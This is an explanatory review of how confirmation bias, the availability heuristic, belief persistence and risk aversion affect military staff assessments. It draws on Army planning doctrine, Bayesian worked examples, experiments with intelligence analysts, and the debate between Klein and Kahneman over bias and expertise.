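# Confirmation bias and the availability heuristic in military staffs: evidence, mechanisms and debiasing

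## What do these biases mean, and where do they enter a staff's work?

Psychologists have studied confirmation bias and the availability heuristic since the 1960s and 1970s, and military researchers have since looked for them in officers. Confirmation bias means seeking, weighting or interpreting evidence in ways that favour a belief one already holds. The availability heuristic means judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Belief persistence and risk aversion are also relevant. Belief persistence means keeping a belief after the grounds for it have been withdrawn or outweighed by other evidence. Risk aversion means preferring a safer option to a gamble with an equal or better average result.

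All four matter to armies because commanders seldom see the enemy themselves. They act on an account that other officers have pieced together from incomplete and contradictory reports, some of which the enemy may have planted. Most of the experiments with officers took place between 1989 and 2005 and used simulated battles. The newest evidence, from 2025 and 2026, comes from tests of training and AI aids.

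### From the first report to the decision

A staff is the group of officers who gather and interpret information for a commander and prepare plans and orders. In a US Army brigade, a force of a few thousand soldiers, the intelligence officer leads the work on the enemy and the operations officer leads the work on the brigade's own plan. Together they maintain a situation assessment, a working account of what enemy and friendly forces are doing and what is likely to happen next.

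The Army has a formal procedure for staff work, the military decision-making process. *Military Decision-Making Process* (Kuczynski, 2023) names FM 5-0, a field manual of May 2022, as the governing doctrine. *Cognitive Biases in Military Decision Making* (Janser, 2007) lists the seven steps: the staff receive a mission, analyse it, develop several courses of action (candidate plans), test each in a war game, compare them, obtain the commander's approval for one, and write the orders.

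Suppose a brigade is defending a river and must work out whether the enemy will cross in the north or in the south. The staff begin with maps, the higher headquarters' order and any existing intelligence. They separate facts from assumptions, but the distinction is loose. In the Center for Army Lessons Learned's *Military Decisionmaking Process* (2015), a handbook for junior leaders, a fact can be any statement that people consider true at the time. An assumption is a supposition that planners treat as true, without proof, because they cannot go on planning otherwise. Staff are supposed to turn assumptions into facts as soon as they can. They write down what they need to know, the commander marks the most important questions as priorities, and the staff draw up a collection plan that assigns patrols, drones and other sensors to find the answers.

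The staff next estimate what the enemy will do. Under the Army's manual on the subject, *ATP 2-01.3* (2021), they work out the enemy's likely objectives, list the courses of action open to the enemy commander, rank them from most to least likely and mark the most dangerous. If time is short, they develop at least the most likely and the most dangerous. The commander then approves a plan optimised against the most likely course, with contingency options in case the enemy does something else. The plan therefore depends heavily on the ranking, although according to the manual nobody can predict which course the enemy will choose. The map overlays that show where enemy units will be are based largely on assumption, especially when the enemy is attacking and has not yet settled into positions that scouts can find.

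The staff brief the commander on the facts and assumptions, the enemy estimate, the shortage of resources, and the plan for collecting more information. The commander, who has meanwhile been doing a separate analysis, gives guidance and later chooses among the courses of action that the staff have war-gamed against the enemy overlays.

### Where interpretation enters

The brigade's officers are 70% sure that the attack will come in the south. They must first decide what information to seek, and the natural choice is to send the drones south.

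Peter Wason devised a well-known laboratory version of this in 1960. People see the numbers 2, 4, 6 and try to discover the rule behind them by proposing other triplets. Most guess something like "successive even numbers", propose 8, 10, 12, hear that it fits, and grow confident. In one version the rule is that the numbers increase, and a person who proposes only triplets that fit the guess will never find this out. *Confirmation Bias* (Nickerson, 1998), a review of the experimental literature, stresses that such behaviour is unwitting, unlike the case that a lawyer builds for a client. It also stresses that the behaviour appears even in people who have no stake in the answer, so an intelligence officer need not be proud or stubborn to fall into it. The analogy to the drones is imperfect, since a search of the south could also find nothing. It applies when the enemy would put vehicles in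 the south under either plan, as a main attack or as a feint, because then finding them there settles very little.

Confirmation bias can enter when an officer decides whether to believe a report. If a patrol reports bridging equipment in the north, an officer who expects a southern attack may call it a deception, a depot or a mistake by tired soldiers. Any of these explanations may be right, but an officer who demands more proof of this report than of one that pointed south would be showing confirmation bias. An experiment with Army intelligence analysts has tested for this bias directly.

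Availability also affects belief by shaping the background sense of what enemies usually do. In *Heuristics and Biases in Military Decision Making* (2010), Williams imagined two lieutenants estimating the risk of roadside bombs. One has witnessed attacks and the other has read about them in situation reports. The witness will probably give the higher estimate, though the actual risk is the same for both. This is an illustration, not backed by data, and the witness may be the better judge, having noticed things that reports leave out.

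The planning procedure may itself strengthen the effect of the availability heuristic. In *Biases in Estimating Probabilities*, a chapter from a book for CIA analysts, Richards Heuer observed that constructing a detailed scenario makes an event easier to imagine, so it seems more probable. A staff short of time will draw full overlays for one or two enemy courses of action and write a few lines on the rest. If Heuer is right, the courses with overlays should seem more likely simply because someone drew them in detail. A related error is mirror-imaging, the assumption that the enemy thinks as the analyst does. In *EMLCOA 2.0*, which discusses how the Marine Corps teaches its junior officers to estimate the enemy's most likely course of action, the Marine officers Scribner and Terhune thought this was perhaps the most common trap.

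Bias can also enter through memory, because officers write logs and keep running estimates but work from what they recall in conversation. Nickerson describes studies by Deanna Kuhn in which people asked to recall one of their theories and the evidence they had seen about it tended to remember the two as fitting better than they did. Belief persistence can also affect the staff's judgment. Suppose the 70% estimate rested partly on a prisoner's statement, and the interrogators later decide that the prisoner was lying. Someone strikes the statement from the log, but the 70% may stay, along with the overlays, patrol routes and artillery positions that officers have since based on it.

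Finally, the staff shorten their account as they pass it upward. "We think the south, about 70%, partly on one source" easily becomes "the enemy will attack in the south". A commander who hears only the second sentence cannot tell that the staff saw about a 30% chance of being wrong. The Center for Army Lessons Learned warns that an unstated assumption may do more harm than a stated one that turns out false, and staff can easily present assumptions as facts in a briefing.

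Risk aversion enters mainly at the decision. If one plan will certainly preserve six of the brigade's ten companies, and another offers an even chance of preserving all ten or only four (an average of seven), a commander who takes the certain six is risk-averse. That choice isn't necessarily a mistake, and may be quite sensible if four companies could not hold the river. Janser describes a less defensible kind of risk aversion, in which a bad and emotionally painful outcome leaves a person overcautious even when the odds are good. Caution could also affect the staff's work before the decision. Planning against the enemy's most dangerous course of action is a legitimate preference, but judging that course more probable because it is frightening is an error of belief.

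### A standard for error

Calling any of this an error requires a standard to judge it by. *Measuring Human Capabilities* (2015), a National Research Council study of how the US Army might assess recruits, describes cognitive biases as ways of thinking that produce errors, or at least depart from normative rules. It adds that mental shortcuts often lead to good decisions, and in some settings to better ones than deliberate methods do.

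For beliefs, the usual normative rule is Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability that fixes how far a new piece of evidence should move an opinion. If the attack must come either in the south or in the north, its odds form is:

P(south | report) / P(north | report) = [P(south) / P(north)] × [P(report | south) / P(report | north)]

The vertical bar means "given". The left side is the odds on the south after the report. The right side has the odds before the report, followed by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the report if the attack were coming in the south divided by its probability if the attack were coming in the north.

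The staff start with a 70% probability that the attack will come in the south, which is odds of 7 to 3. Bridging equipment in the north is three times as likely if the attack is coming there, so the likelihood ratio for the south is 1/3. Multiplying gives odds of 7 to 9, or a probability of 7/16, about 44%. This one report should have moved the staff from fairly confident in the south to leaning slightly north. An officer who treats the report as neutral is in effect using a ratio of 1, and stays at 70%. One who thinks the enemy might be staging a feint, and so rates the equipment only twice as likely under a northern attack, arrives at 7 to 6, or about 54% for the south.

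The likelihood ratio measures diagnosticity, which is how much more likely a piece of evidence is if one hypothesis is true than if another is. Nickerson explains that an observation is diagnostic to the degree that this ratio differs from 1. If heavy enemy radio traffic is equally likely wherever the enemy plans to attack, its ratio is 1 and it should not change a staff's estimate. A staff that expects a southern attack may still count the traffic as support because it is what they would expect to hear. If they treat it as twice as likely under a southern attack, their confidence in that attack rises from 70% to 82% without justification. People often ask how well an observation fits the favoured hypothesis but neglect to ask how well it fits the rival. Nickerson notes that Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth-Marom traced much of what researchers call confirmation bias to this omission.

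A second, independent sighting in the north, again three times as likely under a northern attack, would bring the odds to 7 to 27, or about 21% for the south. Multiplication gives the same product in any order, so the same independent reports should leave a staff with the same belief whichever came first. A difference caused only by the sequence is an order effect, called primacy if the early reports weigh too much and recency if the late ones do. Two reports of the same trucks are not independent and should count as one.

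Bayes' rule is less useful on a real battlefield, where the staff must estimate the likelihood ratio rather than being told it is three. An officer with good reason to suspect deception may properly choose a smaller figure. Staying at 70% after the report therefore proves bias only when the observer knows how strong the evidence was, which is easier to arrange in an experiment than in a war.

Under the rule, people can also turn out to be wrong without having been biased. In 1941 the British repeatedly let the Germans learn of dates for an offensive in Libya, then cancelled them for plausible reasons, and the real attack surprised Rommel. Williams treats this as deliberately exploiting availability, since the pattern of preparation and cancellation would come to Rommel's mind. That may be so, but each cancellation also gave the Germans good reason to treat the next preparations as weaker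 evidence of an attack. A staff that followed Bayes' rule and didn't suspect a trick would have discounted them too.

### Comparing options and recognising situations

The formal planning process assumes that officers reach good decisions by generating several options and comparing them. The psychologist Gary Klein concluded that experienced people seldom decide this way. His *Strategies of Decision Making* (1989) drew on studies of about 450 decisions by more than 150 people, including tank platoon leaders, battle commanders and fire commanders.

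His alternative is the recognition-primed decision model. An experienced officer recognizes a situation as a familiar type, and so has a sense of which goals are feasible, which cues matter, what should happen next and what one normally does. The officer then imagines taking that typical action. If it seems to work, the officer goes ahead; if it has a flaw, the officer repairs it or turns to the next most typical action. The officer does not score alternatives side by side, and aims for a workable option rather than the best one.

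One of Klein's cases came from an Army brigade staff in a five-hour exercise. The operations officer wanted to delay an enemy advance and picked a wooded choke point, where engineers could crater the road and mine its sides. Colleagues objected that no observer could direct artillery there. When someone suggested scattering mines by artillery or aircraft, someone else pointed out that those do not work among trees. The officer turned to an open area only after that. Klein's team counted 27 decisions, estimated that about 20 took less than a minute, and found signs of side-by-side comparison of options in one.

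Other observations suggest that the formal comparison is sometimes for show. Klein described staff exercises in which subordinates already knew which option they preferred and presented rejected ones to fill out the comparison. Thirty-six years later, Brender (2025), a retired major who had taught the process, wrote in *Risk-Decision Methodology* of staffs that habitually produced the one course of action the commander had directed, plus two throwaways. The process also has defenders, including Hammel, who called it tried and proven in *The 7-Step Model*. Klein himself granted that comparison works better when people are inexperienced, face unfamiliar conditions, or have to prepare for an opponent's worst case, and much staff work is done under these conditions.

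Klein was much more critical of the idea of bias. He argued that the evidence for it came from artificial laboratory tasks, and that biases seemed to have very little effect outside them. He also argued that, with hindsight, a critic can explain any error as a bias. If a ship's crew mistakes a harmless aircraft for an attacker, the critic can say they expected an attack too strongly; if they miss a real attacker, the critic can say they paid too little attention to what they had reason to expect. I think the second argument is right about many after-the-fact diagnoses, and it is a good reason for settling how much weight the evidence deserves before anyone knows the outcome. The first does not follow from Klein's own data, because he recorded which ways of deciding people used and how often, not whether they read the situation correctly.

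The survey evidence does not settle the dispute either. *Assessing Military Professionals' Endorsement of Decision-Making Assumptions* (Mattingsdal, 2026) asked 225 members of the Norwegian armed forces, with an average age of about 26, how far they agreed with eleven common claims about good decisions that Klein had collected and criticised. Their answers fell into two loose clusters, one about planning and structure and the other about analysis and evidence. The claim that biases distort decisions fitted neither cluster, and Mattingsdal dropped it from the analysis. The survey measured what the respondents believe about making decisions and did not test how well they make them.

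The two accounts differ on how officers choose a plan, but both depend on a correct reading of the situation. In the formal process, a staff that has ranked the southern attack first will compare three plans for meeting it. In Klein's model, an officer who has recognised a southern attack will test one plan for meeting it. As a safeguard, the officer is supposed to reassess when events violate expectations. But an officer who has already explained away the bridging equipment in the north as a feint will not see it as a violation, and so will not reassess.

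## Do officers favour evidence that fits their first assessment?

Researchers use "confirmation bias" for several errors that an officer who expects an attack in the south could make about bridging equipment in the north. In biased search, the officer never sends a patrol north to look. In biased weighting, the officer agrees that the equipment points north but gives it less weight than an equally strong sign in the south. In biased interpretation, the officer decides that the equipment must belong to a feint and so points south. If the equipment's true likelihood ratio for the south is 1/3, an officer who underweights it uses a ratio such as 2/3, or 1 at the extreme, while an officer who reinterprets it uses a ratio above 1.

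Experiments often fail to show whether people give contrary evidence too little weight or misread it as support. In 2001 Carlson and Russo asked people to judge a lawsuit, and those who already leaned towards one side rated new evidence as more favourable to it than unbiased raters did. Cheikes, Brown and colleagues (2004), in *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, pointed out two possible explanations. People who favoured the plaintiff may have thought the defendant's evidence helped the plaintiff, or they may have seen that it helped the defendant but given it less weight. The difference matters to a staff because several contrary reports can still add up if an officer gives each one too little weight, whereas a report misread as support gives the officer another reason to feel sure.

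The evidence on military people is fairly good for biased weighting and much thinner for the other two.

### What Army analysts did with contrary reports

In the experiment closest to a staff's real work, reported in *Expert decision-making in evolving situations* (1989), Tolcott, Marvin and Lehner gave pairs of US Army intelligence analysts a realistic battlefield scenario and asked them to predict the enemy's avenue of approach, the route its attacking force would take. According to Cheikes and colleagues, each pair chose the most likely of three avenues and stated its confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. The pairs then received three rounds of 15 intelligence reports and gave a new estimate after each round. In every round, three reports supported one of the two most likely avenues, three supported the other, and nine were neutral. At the end, the pairs rated how far each of the 45 reports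 contradicted or supported the avenue they thought most likely, on a scale from −2 to +2.

The analysts initially disagreed about where the enemy would attack. Whatever they had chosen, their confidence was generally high and tended to rise as the reports came in. Some of this rise was legitimate, even though the reports favoured the two leading avenues equally, because they also counted against the third. Suppose a pair of analysts starts at 60% for avenue A, 25% for B and 15% for C, and each report is twice as likely if the attack is coming by the avenue it supports than if it is coming by either of the others. A round of three reports for A and three for B multiplies the weights of A and B by eight and leaves C's unchanged. Confidence in A should then rise to 69% after one round and 71% after three. A pair that started at 60% for B should become more confident in B by the same amount.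 Confidence was biased only if it rose more than the fall in C justified.

The ratings are better evidence. Tolcott and colleagues found that the analysts weighted supporting reports significantly more heavily than contrary ones. Because the pairs backed different avenues, the same report could support one pair's choice and contradict another's, so the gap is hard to explain by a difference in the strength of the reports. The analysts usually recognised contrary reports as contrary, but still gave them less weight, often treated them as neutral, and sometimes attributed them to enemy deception.

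One weakness is that the pairs rated the reports only after the third round. An analyst who had settled on avenue A by then may have marked down a report that seemed troubling when it arrived. In that case the ratings partly measure how people justify a conclusion, not only how they reach it. The situation was also a simulation, with no lives at stake.

Tolcott later described the result more strongly in a paper included in Collyer (1992), *The 27th International Applied Military Psychology Symposium*. He wrote that the analysts had shown an overwhelming tendency to regard new information as confirming their early judgments, as if they had built a model of the enemy's plan and distorted the reports to fit it. This describes biased interpretation, whereas the 1989 paper mostly describes biased weighting. The 1989 account is probably the safer guide, because it records that analysts usually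 recognised contrary reports as contrary. A later experiment at the MITRE Corporation, with civilians and former intelligence analysts, also found that people seldom read contrary evidence as support but did weight evidence towards the hypothesis they favoured.

### When is it reasonable to suspect a trick?

Enemies do plant false reports, so an analyst who calls a contrary report deceptive may be right. Suppose the analyst expects an attack in the south, but the staff sees bridging equipment in the north. Suppose also that the staff would see this 60% of the time if the attack were coming in the north, and 20% of the time if it were coming in the south, which already allows for some bluffing. Under Bayes' rule, the sighting is neutral only if the second figure is also 60%, meaning that an enemy attacking in the south would show equipment in the north as often as one attacking there. The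 sighting supports an attack in the south only if the figure is higher still. Some enemies may feint that often, but the analyst needs a reason to think so.

Tolcott's analysts sometimes suspected that contrary reports were deceptive, but a staff that took deception seriously would have been as suspicious of reports that agreed with its assessment. Heuer, in *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception*, concluded that deception seldom fails when it exploits what the target already believes. He also thought that leaks do the deceiver little harm, because the target tends to fit conflicting information into the existing picture. If he is right, an enemy who knows that the brigade expects an attack in the south will put the dummy tanks there, and the reports most likely to be false are the ones that nobody in the headquarters wants to question.

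### Is it wrong to look where you expect something?

Biased search is harder to demonstrate. Tolcott and colleagues wrote that their analysts sought confirming evidence, but every pair received the same 45 reports, so the analysts had little chance to choose evidence in the main part of the procedure. Tolcott's later paper describes another experiment, from 1989, in which analysts who could select the items they wanted information about were more likely to attend to contrary evidence than analysts who simply received reports. This may be because someone who has chosen a question has admitted that the answer might matter. The result concerns how analysts used the information they requested, and does not show that they asked the most useful questions. In further experiments, published in 1988, Tolcott's team reduced the bias with a brief orientation on errors of judgment, and also with displays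 that made the uncertainty about enemy positions explicit.

Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha raised a more basic objection in 1987. They argued that "positive testing", which means looking where a hypothesis predicts that something will happen, is often a sensible way to find out whether the hypothesis is false. Cheikes and colleagues acknowledge that it may sometimes be the only way. Positive testing worked badly in Wason's number puzzle because the true rule was broader than the rule most people guessed. It works well when the true rule is narrower than the guess. For example, a person who guesses "any increasing numbers" when the true rule is "numbers that go up by two" can propose 1, 5, 9, which fits the guess, and will learn that the guess is wrong.

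A drone flight is more useful to a staff when the rival hypotheses differ more in what they predict it will find. Suppose the brigade from the earlier example, which is 70% sure of a southern attack, has only one flight available. The table lists three sites it could inspect.

| Site | Chance of seeing tanks if the attack is southern | Chance of seeing tanks if it is northern | Confidence in the south if tanks are there | Confidence in the south if they are not |
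|---|---|---|---|---|
| Southern assembly area | 0.9 | 0.8 | 72% | 54% |
| Northern assembly area | 0.1 | 0.9 | 21% | 95% |
| Southern ford | 0.9 | 0.1 | 95% | 21% |

The enemy would park tanks at the southern assembly area under almost any plan. Seeing them there multiplies the 7 to 3 odds in favour of the south by 0.9/0.8, which gives 21 to 8, or 72%. The staff will probably see tanks and feel vindicated, but they will have learned almost nothing. Even an empty field would leave the south ahead at 54%, so no result of this flight could change the staff's best guess. A flight over the northern assembly area could change it, because tanks there would multiply the odds by 0.1/0.9 and lower confidence in the south to 21%. Their absence would raise it to 95%. A staff that follows the evidence will name the right sector 90% of the time after the northern flight, against 70% after the southern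 flight or no flight.

Looking at the southern ford is a positive test, but it is just as informative as looking at the northern site. The enemy would bring tanks to the ford only for a southern attack, so an empty ford would count against the staff's theory. A rule that told officers to seek disconfirming evidence by always looking in the other sector would exclude both southern sites, even though the ford is an excellent place to look.

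Positive testing does better still when there are many possibilities. Suppose the enemy could cross at any of ten places, and the staff give one of them a 50% chance and split the rest equally among the others. A reliable look at the favourite then has a 50% chance of showing where the enemy will cross. A look at any other place will probably find nothing and raise the favourite's probability only to about 53%. Sending the drone to the expected place is therefore the right decision, and it would be a mistake to call it confirmation bias.

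Finding that people look for what they expect does not by itself show that they are biased, because the experimenter also has to know how likely the same observation was under the rival hypothesis. None of the experiments with officers described here reports search results in those terms.

### Beliefs that officers bring with them

*Challenges to Creative Thinking*, by Zwald, Berejikian and colleagues, examines what officers rely on when they first assess a crisis and most of the important facts are unknown. The survey experiments involved 479 active-duty American officers at military colleges in the academic years 2017–18 and 2018–19. In the relevant part, each officer read one of three short scenarios, assigned at random. In all three, the United States had troops on an ally's soil to deter a rival. The rival had mobilised, and intelligence analysts were unsure whether this was a political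 protest or the start of a land grab. The scenarios differed only in whether the crisis was conventional, nuclear or cyber.

The officers chose between standing firm, which meant strengthening the existing military posture, and a limited strike on the capability the rival had deployed. They then explained their choice in writing, and coders sorted the explanations by their main line of reasoning. Most officers reasoned from military costs, benefits and risks (realpolitik). Nearly 40% reasoned instead from international rules, diplomacy and alliances (classic liberalism) or from the value of life and ideas of right and wrong (moral reasoning).

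| Main reasoning | Officers who recommended a limited strike | Officers who recommended standing firm |
|---|---|---|
| Realpolitik | 89% | 55% |
| Classic liberalism | 10% | 32% |

Moral reasoning accounts for the small remainder in each column. The mix of reasoning did not differ significantly among the three kinds of crisis or among the services. Zwald and colleagues concluded from this that officers rely inflexibly on fixed beliefs to fill gaps in their knowledge.

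The officers' reasoning was clearly linked to their recommendations, but the direction of the link is uncertain. They chose first and explained afterwards, so some may have written down the argument that best suited a choice they had made for other reasons. The conclusion about flexibility is weaker still. Each officer saw only one scenario, so the experiment could not show whether the same person would reason differently about a cyber attack and a tank column. The experiment also stopped at the first recommendation, so it did not test for confirmation bias, which would appear only if officers refused to change their views when new reports came in. Bayes' rule allows people to start from different prior beliefs, and someone who thinks rivals usually bluff will reasonably recommend patience at first.

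*Investigating the use of belief-bias to measure acceptance of false information* (Thomson and Frangia, 2024) comes closer to biased interpretation, though it concerns arguments and not battlefield reports. It examines cadets at West Point, the US Military Academy, for belief bias, the tendency to judge whether an argument is valid by whether one already accepts its conclusion. An argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, even when the premises are false. "Every army with tanks wins its wars; this army has tanks; so it will win" is valid, although its first premise is false. "An army that crosses a river needs bridging equipment; this army has bridging equipment; so it will cross the river" is invalid even if every statement in it is true, because armies also keep such equipment for later.

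The experimenters attributed arguments about the American withdrawal from Afghanistan to different sources and asked the cadets to judge them. The cadets were significantly better at rejecting an invalid argument built on true facts than at accepting a valid argument built on false ones. Judging by their confidence scores, they apparently did not notice this difficulty. They were more critical of arguments about US capabilities when these came from civilians, and they rejected valid arguments from their peers slightly but significantly more often than those from senior military or civilian figures. Cadets who scored high on perfectionism and inquisitiveness in a personality test did better.

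The cadets' main error, rejecting conclusions that rested on false facts, would often be harmless in a headquarters, because intelligence officers should reject such conclusions. The effect of the source is more worrying. An argument that the attack will come in the north, for example, has the same logic whether a lieutenant or a colonel makes it, but the cadets did not always judge arguments independently of their source.

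### Do analysts deserve their reputation?

Nobody has tested whether Tolcott's result holds for today's intelligence analysts in the same kind of exercise. The most relevant recent evidence is a Dutch study, published in 2024, in which 62 military intelligence analysts and officer cadets worked through four paper-and-pencil problems on the first day of a training course. Each problem had a table listing two hypotheses and twelve items of evidence, with each item's credibility and whether it was consistent with each hypothesis.

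The designers chose the numbers so that different ways of weighing the evidence would lead to different answers. Suppose hypothesis A has five items for it and four against, while B has three for and none against. A person who counts only the supporting items will choose A, while one who subtracts the contrary items from the supporting ones, or counts only the contrary items, will choose B. A second problem distinguished between these last two methods.

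Of the 62 Dutch participants, 41 (66%) balanced the evidence for and against. Twelve (19%) relied only on supporting evidence, which the researchers took as confirmation bias, and nine (15%) relied only on contrary evidence. On the same problem, 57% of 161 staff and students at a British university had given the answer consistent with counting only supporting evidence. When two further problems varied the credibility of the evidence, 83% of the Dutch participants correctly changed their choice. Nearly all of those who had balanced the evidence did so, but only a third of those who had relied on contrary evidence alone did.

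These results count against the idea that analysts habitually add up only the evidence that supports a theory. They do not contradict Tolcott's findings, because the Dutch participants had not committed to a first assessment and then received reports that undermined it. They also had a table showing what each item meant, whereas Tolcott's analysts had to work that out themselves. An analyst who has wrongly marked the bridging equipment "neutral" can add up the table correctly and still reach the wrong answer.

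In a 1996 American test of critical-thinking training, officers abandoned a hypothesis too readily on some problems and held on to one too long on others.

### The critics of bias research

Klein's objection that the evidence for biases comes from artificial tasks became part of a wider movement called naturalistic decision making, which studies how experienced people decide in their normal work. *Decision Making in Action* (Klein, Orasanu and colleagues, 1993) describes such work as involving changing conditions, reactions in real time, ill-defined goals and knowledgeable people. The book came out of a 1989 workshop in Dayton, Ohio, which the Army Research Institute paid for and Tolcott attended.

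Some of the movement's criticism concerns the choice of test questions. In passages of *Sources of Power* that Collins (2018) reproduces in *Gary Klein on confirmation bias in heuristics and biases research*, Klein borrowed an example from the psychologist Lola Lopes. Kahneman and Tversky had demonstrated the availability heuristic by asking whether letters such as R appear more often in the first or the third position of a word. People find it easier to think of words that begin with R, and most wrongly chose the first position. But twelve of the twenty consonants they could have used are more common in first position, so the shortcut gives the right answer for those. Kahneman and Tversky took theirs from the other eight. Klein added that several studies in natural settings had found no confirmation bias.

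Klein also supported his argument about the ship's crew with figures from a real case. In July 1988 an American warship in the Persian Gulf shot down an Iranian airliner that its crew took for an attacking fighter. Over the previous month, American forces in the region had challenged aircraft 150 times. Iranian military aircraft received 83% of the challenges, and aircraft that proved to be commercial received 1.3%. Klein argued that if a fighter had sunk the ship, critics would have accused the crew of ignoring these base rates. Collins was not sure that the share of challenged aircraft is the right base rate. One could equally ask how many aircraft on that route were airliners. That uncertainty supports Klein in one respect, because critics who can choose the base rate afterwards can nearly always find one that makes the crew look foolish.

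This criticism is much weaker against Tolcott's work. He gave trained analysts the kind of problem they were trained for, and decided what the reports supported before seeing their answers. It was still an exercise, and the enemy did not respond to the analysts' conclusions. But a critic who rejects it as artificial must also reject many of the exercises in which naturalistic researchers watched officers plan.

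Marvin Cohen, who also contributed to the 1993 book, argued in *Decision Making "Biases" and Support for Assumption-Based Higher-Order Reasoning* that the idea of confirmation bias rests on too narrow a view of how people handle conflicting evidence, and of how they ought to. In his account, people extend existing knowledge to a new situation by adopting assumptions, using them, and revising them when necessary. By that standard, an officer who assumes that the bridging equipment at the river is a feint and goes on planning has done nothing wrong yet. A staff could not work if it reopened the whole assessment for every odd report. The risk is that the officer forgets that the feint is an assumption, or keeps it without review when a radio intercept, a new road and a captured map in the north each need a further assumption to explain them.

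Cohen's account reasonably describes good practice. It is also compatible with Tolcott's results, because an analyst who doesn't keep count of the assumptions will look the same as one who underweights contrary reports. The disagreement is mostly about whether to call the habit a bias or a useful habit that people sometimes fail to monitor.

### When should a commander trust an experienced officer's reading?

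Klein and Daniel Kahneman, the leading figure on the other side, spent several years trying to find out where they disagreed. In their 2009 paper *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, they reported that they agreed on most of the important issues. They treated skilled intuition as recognition, as Klein's model does, and held that it develops only under two conditions.

- **A valid environment.** There must be stable relationships between cues that people can identify and what happens next, or between such cues and the results of possible actions.
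- **An opportunity to learn it.** People need prolonged practice, with feedback that is rapid and unequivocal.

Experienced fire commanders can learn to sense when a floor is about to collapse, because buildings give warning signs and the commanders have seen many fires. People who pick individual stocks have no reliable signs to learn from, even over a long career.

Kahneman and Klein put war in the same class as poker, as both highly valid and very uncertain. Good moves reliably improve the chances of success without guaranteeing it. This seems right for much of a staff's work. Tanks need firm ground, a river crossing needs bridges or a ford, and ammunition has to move before an offensive does. An officer who knows this will read a map better than one who does not.

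Unlike firefighters, officers face an opponent who tries to make the available cues less reliable. In *Training Critical Thinking Skills for Battlefield Situation Assessment* (1996), Cohen, Freeman and colleagues argued that complex battles are usually novel, and that the enemy has an interest in hiding the real pattern of its actions and displaying a misleading one. They concluded that experienced officers need some way of noticing when their recognition of a situation is weak, and of checking it.

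Officers' lack of opportunity to learn is probably the larger problem. Few have predicted many real attacks, and war can give misleading feedback when they do. Kahneman and Klein cite an early twentieth-century physician who seemed to have a gift for predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He checked each suspicion by feeling the patient's tongue with unwashed hands, and so infected the patients himself. A staff's prediction can also affect the outcome. If the staff predicts an attack in the south, and the enemy cancels after seeing the commander move the reserve there, the staff will find it hard to tell whether the prediction was right. Exercises give better feedback because the officers playing the enemy can reveal their plan the same afternoon.

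Good feedback can help people estimate probabilities accurately, as weather forecasters have shown. They began to express their predictions of rain as probabilities in 1965, and ten years of results showed that when they gave a 70% chance, it rained very close to 70% of the time. Tolcott describes this work in Collyer's volume. Intelligence officers could get similar feedback in exercises by writing down a percentage for each enemy course of action and comparing it afterwards with what the enemy did.

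Expertise can also vary within one intelligence section. Kahneman and Klein drew on a 1992 review by James Shanteau, who listed photo interpreters among the professions in which experience produces skill and intelligence analysts among those in which experienced people perform poorly. Shanteau thought that unchanging material favours good performance, and a photo interpreter studies a still image, while an analyst has to predict what a moving and secretive opponent will do. A commander might therefore reasonably trust the section's judgment that the vehicles in a photograph carry bridging equipment, but be more careful with its judgment that they are part of a feint.

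How confident officers sound is not much help in telling these cases apart. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure that he could foresee how each would do. The training school's results showed that his assessments were nearly worthless, but he felt just as sure that he knew each candidate. He and Klein concluded that confidence often depends more on how consistent the available information is than on how good it is, so flimsy, repetitive evidence can make people very sure. An analyst who has set aside the contrary reports as neutral or deceptive is left with reports that all agree, and will feel confident for that reason.

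## Do early beliefs survive later reports and retractions?

Tolcott's analysts kept to their first assessment through 45 reports. In other experiments, people instead moved too far towards whatever they heard last. These habits can produce order effects, known as primacy and recency respectively.

The order in which events happen can be informative. Tanks that drove north on Monday and south on Tuesday are now in the south. But the order in which reports reach a headquarters is often accidental. For example, one patrol may have a working radio while another has to walk back.

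### A model of how beliefs move

The psychologists Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn published their belief-adjustment model in 1992. A person starts from the current belief, which they call the anchor, and adjusts it after each report. The adjustment is proportional to the room left to move. If B is the current belief on a scale from 0 to 1, and s is the strength of the report on the same scale, then:

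- after a supporting report, the new belief is B + s × (1 − B)
- after a contrary report, the new belief is B − s × B

Here, a report's strength combines its content with the person's sensitivity to that kind of evidence. Hogarth and Einhorn treated the two separately, with one constant for sensitivity to contrary evidence and another for supporting evidence.

Suppose an officer thinks a southern attack is as likely as not, and receives one supporting and one contrary report, each of strength 0.5.

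| Sequence | Start | After the first report | After the second report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting, then contrary | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| Contrary, then supporting | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.625 |

In both rows, the final belief leans toward the later report, so the model predicts recency. Under Bayes' rule, a report that moves an officer from 50% to 75% has a likelihood ratio of 3, and an equally strong contrary report has a ratio of 1/3, which brings the estimate back to 50%. The officer in the model overshoots 50% because the first report could raise the belief by at most 50 percentage points, while the second could lower it by as much as 75.

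In the model, the gap between the two final beliefs equals the product of the two strengths, here 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, whatever the officer believed at the start. Strong conflicting reports should therefore produce large order effects, weak ones small effects, and two reports that point the same way none. Ibrahim and Shehata (1993), in *INFORMATION SEQUENCE, RESPONSE MODE AND ASSET VALUATION JUDGMENT*, drew the same predictions from the model for financial decisions. In experiments reported in *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993), participants showed recency when the evidence conflicted, as predicted, and more of it when the conflicting items were further apart in value. Training meant to help them understand the task did not remove the recency.

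In the model, the same contrary report lowers a strong belief more than a weak one, a prediction that Adelman, Bresnick and colleagues set out to test in *Information Order Effects on Expert Judgment*. After a contrary report of strength 0.5, a staff that was 90% sure of a southern attack would become 45% sure, a fall of 45 points, while a staff that was 30% sure would fall by only 15. Under Bayes' rule, with a likelihood ratio of 1/3, the falls would be 15 and 17.5 points. The model's confident staff therefore revises its belief far more than Bayes' rule warrants, which is the reverse of what most people mean by confirmation bias.

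Tolcott's analysts did not readily change their early estimates, perhaps partly because of the way they received the reports. Hogarth and Einhorn expected recency mainly from people who revise their estimate after every item. When people make one judgment at the end of a short and simple series, they should anchor on the first item and treat the rest as a single item, which favours primacy. In a long series, people should become less sensitive to each new item, which also favours the early ones. Tolcott's pairs read 15 reports between estimates, so their behaviour doesn't refute the model. But the model is hard to apply to a headquarters, where a watch officer revises the estimate after each message and the commander reads a summary of forty messages at breakfast.

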